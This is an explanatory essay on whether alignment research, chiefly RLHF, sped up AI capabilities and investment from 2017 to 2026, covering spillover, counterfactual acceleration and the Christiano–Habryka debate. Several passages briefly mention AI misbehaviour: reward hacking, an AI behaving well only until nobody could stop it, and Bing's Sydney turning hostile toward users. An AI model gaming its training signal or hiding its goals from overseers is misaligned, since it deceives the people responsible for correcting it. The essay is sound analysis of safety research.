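# Did alignment research on near-frontier models speed up AI capabilities? The evidence from 2023 to 2026

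## What counts as spillover, and why safety researchers worked near the frontier

Alignment research is the part of AI safety that aims to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, even as the systems grow more capable. Much of it now consists of experiments on large language models, which companies train on huge amounts of text and sell as chatbots, coding tools and agents. Companies now use some of its methods to make these products. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the first model is then trained to give answers that the second scores highly.

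Suppose a safety team at an AI company finds a better way to train a model to follow its users' wishes. The company uses the method in its chatbot, and the chatbot sells. Investors then give more money to the company and its rivals, which use the money to train larger models. The team wanted to reduce the danger from powerful AI, but its work may have brought that danger closer.

Hardly anyone denies that progress in alignment and progress in capabilities are connected. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called concrete progress on alignment "very intertwined" with general AI progress, and gave RLHF as an example because it was key to training the early AI assistants. People disagree about how much the safety work added to capabilities and how much sooner anything happened because of it.

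### Spillover and its channels

Spillover is progress in AI capabilities or commercial deployment that results from research whose stated aim was safety. Some writers call it a capabilities externality, which Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) explained in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* with three imaginary models. A researcher starts with model A and wants to improve its score on some measure of safety. Model B gets a better score and is no more capable than A. Model C also gets a better score but is more capable in general, and that extra capability is the externality. Hendrycks and Mazeika did not call it bad in itself. A more intelligent model can avoid more accidents but can also do more damage, so model C's total effect on safety is unclear, unlike model B's.

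Their remedy was for safety papers to report how much a method changes both the safety score and a measure of general ability, such as accuracy at recognising images or points scored in Atari games. They tried this on anomaly detection, the task of spotting inputs unlike a model's training data. More accurate image classifiers tended to be better at it, so a researcher could improve detection just by building a better classifier. Other methods improved detection with little change in accuracy, which shows that, in that field at least, researchers can get the safety gain without the externality.

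This comparison covers higher measured capability, the first and most visible channel of spillover. Work on truthfulness is a typical case. Hendrycks and Mazeika split truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (confidence that matches the chance of being right) and honesty, and pointed out that raising accuracy simply makes a model more capable.

A model can also become more useful without becoming more capable. If users need less effort to draw on the capabilities it already has, a product may become possible even though test scores hardly change. Work to reduce reward hacking, where a model scores well on its training signal without doing the intended task, could have this effect. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that less reward hacking could make AI research agents easier to use for purposes unrelated to safety.

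Spillover can also come through tools and people. Safety teams build training code, collect data and learn how to run large models, all of which can be put to other uses. Anthropic writes in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that several of its future founders worked out "scaling laws" in 2019, showing that models improve predictably with more computation and data, and then led the training of GPT-3, arguably the first modern large language model. It adds in a footnote that the team also wanted AIs that could read and write so that researchers could experiment with systems able to engage with human values. It is debatable whether GPT-3 counts as spillover from safety research, since the work mainly advanced capabilities and safety was one motive among others. But Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017, thought this channel mattered more than RLHF itself. In the discussion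 under his essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he wrote that the big argument for a negative impact was that safety-motivated people had helped train language models.

The last channel is investment. A successful product draws in money and competitors even if nobody learned anything new from the research behind it. In the same discussion, Christiano sensibly proposed measuring this by how many dollars of investment moved forward in time, and how far.

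The reverse of spillover is the alignment tax, the performance a developer gives up or the extra cost it takes on to use a safer method. Safety researchers want this tax to be low because developers weigh it before including a safety feature, and Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend research that lowers it. Sometimes the tax is negative because the safer method also performs better, and companies will adopt such a method without persuasion. But these methods are also the most likely to spill over, so the goals of wide adoption and no effect on capabilities partly conflict.

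### A model that follows instructions

Spillover is hard to count because many results do not belong clearly to either capability or alignment. Suppose a user gives a long letter from a landlord to a language model that has only learned to continue text, and asks for a two-sentence summary that a ten-year-old could follow. The model may well produce another paragraph of the letter, since that is a plausible continuation. After further training on human judgments, it writes the summary.

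The model can be described as more aligned, because it now attempts what the user wanted, or as more capable, because it used to fail at summarising letters and now succeeds. One way to try to separate the two is to give the original model a carefully built prompt with several letters and summaries as examples. If it then summarises well, it already had the ability, and training only made that ability easier to reach. This makes little difference to the customer, who was never going to write such a prompt.

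Pachocki's distinction between goal alignment and value alignment helps somewhat. Goal alignment is whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal it is given. Value alignment is whether it holds to broader principles when instructions are unclear or conflicting, or when the situation is unfamiliar. He describes work on goal alignment as extremely relevant in practice, but sees the long-term importance of alignment research in value alignment. The landlord's letter is a matter of goal alignment, where commercial and safety interests are nearly the same. Hendrycks and Mazeika similarly complained that because users prefer smarter models, training a model on user preferences for general tasks makes it smarter. They suggested modelling more lasting human values instead.

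Anthropic drew the lines differently. It sorted its research into capabilities, "alignment capabilities" (new training methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless) and "alignment science" (finding out whether those methods work). It put RLHF in the second group. The company acknowledged that people disputed whether RLHF was really safety research and answered that it was, partly because later safety methods built on it. That may be right, but it only addresses the method's purpose and use, and real safety research can still have a large spillover.

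### How much sooner

How much a research project sped up AI depends on counterfactual acceleration, which is how much earlier something happened than it would have without the research. This is different from how much the research improved performance. If a safety team finds a method that adds 10% to performance, and another group would have found it three months later, the team's contribution is that the 10% gain arrived three months earlier.

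In a simple model, capability *C* grows in proportion to its own level (d*C*/d*t* = *kC*) and doubles every year. A method that raises *C* by 10% then adds as much progress as the field makes in log₂(1.1) years, or about seven weeks. If nobody else would ever have found the method, every later milestone arrives about seven weeks early. If others would have found it after three months, capability from then on is the same as it would have been anyway, so only milestones within those three months arrive early, by about seven weeks at most.

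Researchers at the AI safety company Conjecture thought this reasoning was too comfortable. In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), they argued that few people worked at the cutting edge of machine learning, so it might have taken a long time for someone else to pick up an idea that looked obvious. They added that small early gains compound, and that the total would be large if every alignment researcher excused a small acceleration. An alignment researcher who had worked at DeepMind replied that the "small" gain in their graph amounted to a third to a half of all the time remaining before catastrophe. The replies also give the general rule that, under exponential growth, the acceleration equals the time the rest of the field would have needed to make the same progress, and compounding does not add to it.

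The reply is correct about exponential growth. As another commenter suggested, faster-than-exponential growth behaves differently, though not dramatically. If growth is proportional to the square of *C*, the team that was three months early with its 10% leaves a permanent lead of about eight days. Conjecture's other two points are stronger. Small accelerations add up across many researchers, and "others would have done it soon" is a factual claim about particular people and companies that a growth equation can't settle.

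### The case for working near the frontier

Many safety researchers worked on near-frontier models, meaning models at, or within about a year of, the strongest capability level of their time. They could have kept to small or old models to limit the hazard of spillover, but they chose near-frontier ones largely because of how they expected AI progress to go.

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that powerful AI would probably arrive gradually. A slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build it first, and a slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would already transform the world. If so, the first really dangerous systems will have close predecessors that probably show milder forms of the same faults, and findings from studying those predecessors should carry over. Someone who expects a sudden jump from harmless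 systems to overwhelming ones has much less reason to think so. A gradual transition also leaves more time. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, observed that the slower the takeoff, the more safety work can proceed serially, with each result building on the one before.

By 2023 the leading companies gave this kind of argument as their official reason for working as they did. Anthropic offered four grounds for safety research on large models:

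- the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level
- some safety methods, such as having two AIs debate each other, work only on large models
- researchers need to see how safety methods change as models grow
- if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models can produce convincing evidence of it

Anthropic admitted that this forced "a difficult trade-off" with the risk of speeding up dangerous technology. As an example of its caution, it said it had trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before deploying it publicly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), calling the separation of safety from capabilities a false dichotomy. He wrote that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, but added that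 the ratio of safety progress to capability progress had to rise.

These statements show what the companies argued at the time. They are weaker evidence that the argument was right, since both companies also had commercial reasons to build large models. Hendrycks and Mazeika had already rejected the stronger version of the argument. They wrote that plenty of neglected safety problems needed no new capabilities, and that safety researchers could let the rest of the field advance capabilities and use the results afterwards. People later counted how often safety papers needed a frontier model.

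A second argument, based on overhang, was that acceleration does less harm than it seems to. An overhang is capability that is within reach but unused, so someone can release it suddenly later. Christiano defended RLHF partly on this ground, arguing that without it people would underestimate AI for longer and change would be more abrupt once they noticed. If avoiding a method delays progress by six months, but developers recover four of those months in a rush once somebody adopts it, the net delay is two months. The rush may also come when systems are more dangerous and a month of safety work matters more.

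Altman applied the idea to hardware. He wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was for powerful AI to come soon and then develop slowly, partly because that would reduce the compute overhang. Readers scrutinized this passage in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a LessWrong discussion. One thought it was backwards, because if powerful AI came early, developers would still have a lot of room to increase their computing power. Another took him to mean that a ten-year halt would let chips improve until a small group could build dangerous AI on modest equipment. That is a reasonable worry about a halt in research, but it is less relevant to the ordinary choice between a faster and a slower pace. A third reader pointed to Altman's later fundraising for chip manufacturing, which seems inconsistent with worrying about too much computing power.

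Conjecture made the more general objection that closing an overhang means discovering capabilities sooner. One commenter on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* argued that closing an overhang is clearly good only if the gap would almost certainly close anyway and closing it early would not speed up later progress, for instance by persuading people to spend more. The second condition is hard to meet when research ends up in a popular product that attracts investment, so the overhang argument is weakest in those cases.

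OpenAI continued to see AI progress as gradual. It wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that if progress is continuous, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. It called the release of ChatGPT a Rorschach test, because people saw it as harmful or as a chance to learn depending on how they expected progress to go. In September 2026, Pachocki still wanted to improve alignment alongside capability. But he also wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common.

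### Three tests for a claim of acceleration

Anyone who claims that a particular piece of safety research sped up AI has to show three things.

1. **The safety work contributed.** People with a safety aim devised the method, proved that it worked, or built the version that others copied. It is not enough that a safety paper described an idea which product teams had already reached by themselves.
2. **Others would not have done it soon.** The answer here is a length of time. Useful evidence includes rival groups close to the same result, cheaper substitutes that worked nearly as well, and the commercial pressure to look for one.
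3. **The result mattered for capability or sales.** Models became measurably better, or a product sold that otherwise would not have. A method can be original and widely cited and still change neither.

If a case fails any one of them, there was little or no acceleration. The second is usually the hardest to judge, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the safety team had done something else. Even the work of rival groups is imperfect evidence. In the argument under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic refused to count Anthropic's early use of RLHF as a sign that others would have developed it anyway, because so many of Anthropic's staff had worked on it at OpenAI.

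## How reinforcement learning from human feedback made language models more useful

RLHF's path from safety research to product is fairly easy to follow because many of the same people worked on it throughout. Christiano co-wrote all four papers that took the method from video games to a commercial language model.

### From simulated robots to summaries

Christiano had written about the underlying idea since 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align a powerful AI was to have people rate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and then train the AI towards highly rated actions. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, since consequences are hard to judge and an AI might behave well only until nobody could stop it, but he had ideas for fixing these problems. By his own account, most machine learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 dismissed the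 basic strategy because human ratings cost too much, so they took no interest in its deeper problems. When he joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, he set out to show that a practical number of ratings would be enough.

It is hard to write a formula that rewards a robot for scrambling an egg, and a robot trained on a rough formula may score well without scrambling the egg properly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) connected this difficulty to the worry that AI systems will pursue goals their makers never intended. The team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, asked contractors to watch pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and pick the better one. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm used those predictions as the reward for training a simulated robot or an Atari player.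 People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. With about an hour of people's time, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a behaviour with no obvious formula.

Researchers had already trained agents on human ratings or rankings for years, and Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm followed the same approach Akrour and colleagues had used on much simpler tasks. The new contribution from Christiano's team was making it work with deep neural networks while requiring a manageable amount of human time.

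Christiano wanted to apply RLHF to language models right away and hoped to finish a version in the first half of 2018, but a prototype he built with his colleague Alec Radford in mid-2017 did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in 2017, hoped to start with RLHF and go on to debate, in which AIs argue in front of a human judge. In 2018, Irving began building a larger team to fine-tune language models.

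*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes the team's first result. The researchers used only 5,000 human comparisons to train a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to continue a story in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. People preferred its text to the original model's about 86% of the time. The method worked less well for summaries. After 60,000 comparisons, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the article, yet the contractors who compared the summaries preferred the copied ones to those written by people. The researchers had told the contractors to mark down inaccuracy but not copying, and copying is an easy way to be accurate. Some contractors may also have used copying as a quick check for accuracy.

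Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, fixed much of this with larger models and closer supervision of the contractors. They trained models on Reddit posts and measured how often people preferred a model's summary to the poster's own. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the posters' summaries. In the 6.7-billion-parameter models, longer summaries explained about a third of the advantage of feedback over imitation. The stated motive was still long-term safety. They wrote that a false statement in a summary does little damage and is easy to spot, but that the mistakes of more powerful systems would probably be subtler and more dangerous.

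Outsiders were working along similar lines. Ziegler and colleagues noted that Böhm and colleagues had, at the same time, fitted a reward model to human ratings of summaries and trained a summariser against it. Ziegler's group also took an important part of its method, a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, from earlier work by Jaques and colleagues on music and dialogue. So it seems unlikely that RLHF for language would have stayed undiscovered for long, though neither Böhm's group nor Jaques's was trying to build a general assistant.

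Christiano took over the team when Irving left for DeepMind, and he recalls that the 2020 project refined the method until it seemed ready for production. Some of the team, led by Ryan Lowe, began applying it to OpenAI's products. Christiano left at the start of 2021, and Jan Leike, who had co-written the 2017 paper at DeepMind, succeeded him. The production work became InstructGPT, a set of models that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues made by further training GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

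### How the training works

To make InstructGPT, OpenAI first had about 40 contractors write good answers to roughly 13,000 varied prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This is called supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model was the starting point for RLHF, which has three steps.

The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a contractor ranks them from best to worst. For InstructGPT, each contractor ranked four to nine answers at a time. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine yields 36, so it takes less work than judging each pair separately.

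**Fitting the reward model.** The reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and produces a single number, *r*(*x*, *y*). The difference between two answers' scores gives the predicted probability that a person will prefer answer *a* to answer *b*:

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = σ(*r*(*x*, *a*) − *r*(*x*, *b*)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ)

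Chess ratings work on the same principle, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other. If the contractor did prefer *a*, training adjusts the reward model to reduce this loss:

loss = −log σ(*r*(*x*, *a*) − *r*(*x*, *b*))

In the example of the landlord's letter, the model has written two summaries, and the reward model gives 1.2 to summary A and 0.2 to summary B. The gap is 1.0 and σ(1.0) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts a 73% chance that the contractor will choose A. If she does, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31, and training widens the gap a little. If she chooses B, perhaps because A contains words that no ten-year-old knows, the loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.31. The adjustment is then almost three times as strong, because its size depends on how much probability the reward model gave to the summary she rejected. If the adjustment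 brings the scores to 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B, the predicted chance of B rises from 27% to 45%, and the loss falls to about 0.80. Over tens of thousands of such corrections, the reward model learns what contractors tend to like.

**Training the language model against the reward model.** The model now writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues had published in 2017 as a general-purpose method. If the score were all that counted, the model would soon find strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. So the training maximises the average of

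*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log(π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*))

where π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer *y*, π₀(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and β sets how heavily drift counts. The average of the log ratio is called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The penalty also keeps answers varied, and keeps them similar to the ones on which the reward model learned.

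Suppose the contractor agreed that A was better, so that A still scores 1.2, and let β be 0.2. If the language model has become ten times as likely to write A as it was at the start, the penalty is 0.2 × log 10, or about 0.46, and A's net score is 0.74. Suppose also that some garbled text scores 2.0 because of a flaw in the reward model, but the language model has to become 10,000 times as likely to write it. The penalty is about 1.84, so the text's net score is only 0.16.

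For each prompt, the objective is largest when π(*y*|*x*) is proportional to π₀(*y*|*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β), because the objective equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence from that distribution. RLHF therefore multiplies the starting model's probabilities by a factor that grows with each answer's score. If the starting model was equally likely to write A and B, and A scores 1.0 higher with β at 0.2, the trained model should write A about 150 times as often as B (*e*⁵). An answer that had zero probability in the starting model still has zero probability after training. Real training does not reach this optimum, and developers often repeat the process from a new starting point, but the formula explains why people expect RLHF mostly to bring out abilities that a model already has.

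### What InstructGPT achieved

Ouyang and colleagues tested their models mainly on prompts from OpenAI customers whose prompts had not appeared in training, and had contractors judge the answers. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, they chose InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks that required using only the information in the prompt, such as summarization, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%.

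The judges were a narrow group, and they agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Many of the test prompts also came from people who were already using early InstructGPT models, which was unfair to GPT-3. But contractors who had supplied no training data had similar preferences, and the results changed little on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

All this took very little computation. OpenAI reported that GPT-3's original training took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day of computing at 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9, and the full RLHF version took 60, about 1.6% of the computation used in the original training. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones. They presented this as good news for alignment,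 but it also gave companies a commercial reason to align their models.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) found that plain RLHF made the model worse at several standard tests, including reading comprehension, common-sense sentence completion and translation from French to English. Such losses are known as the alignment tax. To reduce them, the researchers mixed ordinary text prediction back into the training. They added γ log π(*z*) to the objective for passages *z* of the original pretraining text, with γ setting the term's weight. This reversed most of the losses and took the model past GPT-3 on sentence completion, although it still trailed on translation and two reading tests. Increasing β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the model's starting point, worked less well. Mixing in text prediction also gave companies with no interest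 in safety one less reason to avoid RLHF.

### Usefulness and underlying ability

A small InstructGPT model beat a GPT-3 model over a hundred times its size, but much of InstructGPT's advantage came from how people prompted GPT-3. Two members of the InstructGPT team competed, spending an hour each, to find the best text to put before a customer's request so that GPT-3 would treat it as an instruction. With this text added, GPT-3's answers lost to InstructGPT's 71% of the time instead of 85%. On the logistic scale that the reward model uses, this cut the gap roughly in half, from about 1.7 to about 0.9.

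Ouyang and colleagues give a similar example. They asked GPT-3 what a list in a short program was for, and it produced four multiple-choice options instead of an answer. On repeated tries, it answered about half the time. InstructGPT answered reliably, although its explanation was not quite correct.

The clearest measurement came a year later, in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI gave the multiple-choice parts of a set of professional and academic exams to GPT-4 both before and after RLHF. The average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. Individual exams moved in both directions, as these examples show:

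| Exam (multiple-choice part) | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 58.3% | 71.7% |
| LSAT | 67.0% | 72.0% |
| AP Biology | 98.3% | 96.7% |
| SAT Math | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| AP Microeconomics | 90.0% | 76.7% |

OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's ability in exams came mainly from pretraining. Its test suited this question because each prompt included worked examples in the right format, so the model before RLHF did not have to guess what kind of answer was wanted. But OpenAI could not compare written answers fairly, because its way of collecting them favoured a model that follows instructions. Usefulness and ability are hardest to separate in written tasks, which are also most of what customers ask for. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the requests in InstructGPT's data.

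RLHF raised GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, from only slightly better than its predecessor's to much better. But it made GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions, which had been very good, much worse.

GPT-4's RLHF would appear to have had almost no spillover into capabilities by the standard that Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed. If it sped up AI, it did so mostly by making the model's existing abilities easier to use.

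Later training of the same general kind produced further gains. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel told Schulman, by then a leader of this work at OpenAI, that the then-current GPT-4 rated about 100 points above the original on the Elo scale from chess, which means that people preferred the newer version about 64% of the time. Schulman replied that most of the gain came from post-training, which is everything done to a model after pretraining. He credited more and better data, new kinds of annotation, and repeated rounds of release and data collection. Because the rating measures preference, it mixes greater ability with greater convenience, and it does not show how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

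### Would imitation have done nearly as well?

OpenAI (2022) said it trained ChatGPT the same way as InstructGPT, with slight differences in the data. Trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data and used supervised learning on the combined data to fine-tune a model from its GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022. Trainers then ranked alternative replies, and OpenAI ran several rounds of reinforcement learning on the rankings.

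ChatGPT had a stronger base model than GPT-3, a large set of example conversations, RLHF and a free website, so we can't tell from its success which of these mattered. Christiano argued in 2023 that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect with only supervised fine-tuning on good dialogues. He had seen comparisons between an OpenAI model tuned by imitation and its successor, which was tuned by RLHF, and the difference was real but modest. He thought the conversational format, easy access and the public's ignorance of recent progress mattered much more.

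Schulman, whose team Christiano credited with building ChatGPT, largely supported this when Patel asked whether outsiders could have made it with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. He thought they could have come "pretty close" with GPT-3.5 available, but that one round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough. They would have needed to let the model write answers, have people edit them, train on the edited versions and repeat, which he described as looking "a bit more like RL". He also thought that an instruction-following model OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning and released shortly before would have come decently close with a chat interface added, though it was worse at getting facts right and recognising its own limits.

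*LIMA* (2023) took the imitation view furthest. Its team fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on just 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, with no reinforcement learning. They proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which style to use with users. If that were right, a few good examples could replace most of RLHF.

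The hypothesis has not held up well as a general claim. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a model tuned on the same 1,000 general examples with models tuned on 1,000 examples of a specific task, either school mathematics or questions that need several steps of reasoning. The task-specific models did far better at their tasks, which suggests that further training can improve more than style. But those models also learned by imitation, so the result does little to show that reinforcement learning was necessary.

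OpenAI's own comparisons provide more direct evidence. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to the supervised model of the same size about 73% of the time. However, the RLHF model benefited from human rankings on another 33,000 prompts, and nobody tested how well the supervised model would have done with the same amount of extra human effort. The large advantage that Stiennon and colleagues found for RLHF in summarisation has a similar weakness. Their supervised models imitated the summaries Reddit users had written of their own posts, which people liked less than the best models' summaries, whereas Christiano had in mind models that imitated good dialogues.

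There are also reasons in principle to expect imitation to fall short. If a demonstrator gives the date of a minor battle that the model knows nothing about, the model learns to give a date even when it doesn't know one. OpenAI listed this among the problems with ChatGPT's training, explaining that the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, not what the human demonstrator knows. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers, so a rater who notices an invented date can mark it down. Stiennon and colleagues pointed out that imitation also treats all departures from the example alike, so an invented fact may be penalized no more than an unusual choice of word.

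One of Christiano's critics argued in early 2023 that bad answers may matter more than average ones to a company with a reputation to protect. The critic's example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which was hostile to some users. An outside observer had guessed that Microsoft trained Sydney without RLHF, and the critic took its behaviour as a sign that imitation could not produce a viable product. Another participant replied that Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier supervised models from OpenAI and Google did not, so Microsoft may have done the supervised training badly. Sydney is weak evidence for either side because so little is known about how Microsoft trained it.

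Newer experiments compare the two kinds of training with better controls, although they reward correct solutions to problems instead of answers that people like. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), more imitation training raised the scores of Qwen3, an openly available Chinese model, but didn't change its final performance after reinforcement learning. Training on some other imitation data made the final performance significantly worse.

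*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) used imitation and reinforcement learning to teach mathematics to models saved at various points during pretraining. On six tests unrelated to mathematics, imitation lowered scores by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, while reinforcement learning left them essentially unchanged, which is an advantage for anyone building a general assistant. The more problems a model could solve at least once in several attempts before reinforcement learning, the better it did afterward. This is consistent with reinforcement learning making existing abilities more reliable.

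Reinforcement learning probably made ChatGPT better than imitation would have, but Schulman's answer suggests that a determined team could have built something similar without it. Safety research would still deserve some of the credit, because OpenAI's imitation-based alternative to RLHF was partly the Alignment team's work too. That team ran the whole InstructGPT project, including the example answers and the supervised models, and customers were using early supervised versions before the final RLHF models existed.

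Researchers elsewhere trained models to follow instructions using large public collections of language tasks. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on two of these collections, FLAN and T0, and contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. The collections consisted largely of tasks that a computer can score easily, such as classification, which customers seldom wanted. To do better, another company needed realistic requests and people to write good answers to them. It did not need a safety motive, so the remaining question is how soon a product team would have collected such requests and answers.

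## How much sooner ChatGPT brought investment and competition

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Reuters reported a UBS estimate that it had reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023, which would make it the fastest-growing consumer application in history. Christiano published his essay defending RLHF research that month. His main opponent in the comments was Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. Habryka had been telling people for two years that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling language models, and he thought ChatGPT had proved him right.

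Both men eventually put numbers on their views, so we can check how much of their disagreement was about ChatGPT and how much was about RLHF.

### The ten billion dollars

Habryka first estimated that ChatGPT alone was worth about $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities, because it had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He gave RLHF at least half of the credit, since he saw it as almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. That premise was too strong because, as Christiano replied, the underlying model had become significantly more capable between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

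Christiano also found the $10 billion figure unreasonable. AI investment depended on whether OpenAI existed, what Google's leaders decided, how much Microsoft was willing to spend, and how well the transformer (the design behind modern language models) worked. He complained that if each of these factors were given credit on Habryka's scale, together they would explain far more variation in investment than there was.

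Habryka guessed that total AI investment in 2023 would be $200–500 billion, with about $100 billion going to new companies and the rest spent inside firms like Google and Microsoft. He thought the total might vary by about half from year to year, and that half of this variation might depend on which products took off. On these assumptions, product successes would account for $50–125 billion, and ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8 to 20% of that.

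Christiano had not realised that Habryka was defining AI investment so broadly. On that definition, $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5%, which he was probably happy to agree with. He also gave an argument for Habryka's side. When causes are independent, the squares of their effects add up, so a hundred causes that each move investment by $10 billion would together typically move it by only $100 billion.

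They still disagreed about how much sooner powerful AI would arrive because of ChatGPT. Christiano guessed that 2 to 5% more investment would bring it forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Overall, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He expected much of the new money to go straight into general AI, so he counted each dollar as three to five dollars, and he also allowed for a small chance that the race between companies had made a huge difference.

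### Where the weeks come from

If AI progress is proportional to spending, a year with 2 to 5% more spending produces 2 to 5% more progress, or 1.0 to 2.6 weeks' worth. If returns diminish, so that progress grows with the square root of spending, the gain is about half that. Christiano's guess for the effect of the money is therefore close to these simple estimates.

If each dollar ChatGPT brought in counts three to five times, the $10 billion is equivalent to $30–50 billion of ordinary AI investment. That is 6 to 25% of the total, or 3 to 13 weeks of progress. So the multiplier explains most of the gap between the two men's estimates, but Habryka also had to count the effect of the race to reach 16 weeks.

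The multiplier is not absurd. Habryka had guessed that a dollar spent on AI applications speeds up powerful AI only a tenth as much as a dollar spent on pursuing it directly. If a tenth of all AI investment were direct, the average dollar would do 19% as much as a direct one. Each dollar of investment that ChatGPT brought would then speed up powerful AI three times as much as the average dollar if slightly over half of that investment were direct, and five times as much if nearly all of it were.

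Another participant thought Habryka's total was too high. He argued that if four large technology companies each invested $50 billion in a year, each would have to find work for about 55,000 people on typical salaries, when each employed only 100,000 to 200,000 people in total. He guessed that the major companies would together spend about $50 billion. But a smaller total makes ChatGPT's proportional effect larger. If the major companies invested $50 billion and new ones invested Habryka's $100 billion, an extra $10 billion would be 6.7% of the total, or about three and a half weeks of that year's investment.

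All these figures are for ChatGPT as a whole. To estimate RLHF's effect, we also need its share of ChatGPT's effect and the time before something else would have had the same effect. Christiano expected the public's view of AI to catch up with reality by the release of GPT-4 at the latest, and OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, 104 days after ChatGPT. If the same rise in spending would have begun then anyway, ChatGPT added only 104 days of it, or about $2.8 billion at $10 billion a year.

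The table shows how many days earlier powerful AI arrives under different assumptions, if total investment is $300 billion a year and progress is proportional to spending.

| Cause and assumptions | Each dollar counts once | Each dollar counts four times |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, no substitute for a year | 12 days | 49 days |
| RLHF with half the credit, no substitute for a year | 6 days | 24 days |
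| RLHF with half the credit, substitute at GPT-4 | 2 days | 7 days |
| RLHF with a tenth of the credit, substitute at GPT-4 | 0.3 days | 1.4 days |

The one-tenth share for RLHF is only an illustration, as Christiano gave no figure. His view that imitation would have done almost as well implies a small share. The highest and lowest results differ by a factor of about 140, with the multiplier contributing a factor of 4, the date of the substitute 3.5, and RLHF's share 10. Habryka and Christiano mostly calculated effects on investment, but the answer for RLHF depends more on its share of the credit.

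Long after the exchange, Christiano added a footnote about his own influence. He "wildly" guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had put him among the top 100 people accelerating AI, but not the top 10. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in that period and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. Those last two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. They are not an estimate of RLHF's effect, because they include his other work on language models and exclude his colleagues' work.

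### Who else would have done it

Habryka argued that the success of RLHF was not inevitable, since no laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own version by the time ChatGPT came out. He wrote that a year and a half had passed since GPT-3, but it was two and a half years, which strengthens his argument because rivals had longer to try.

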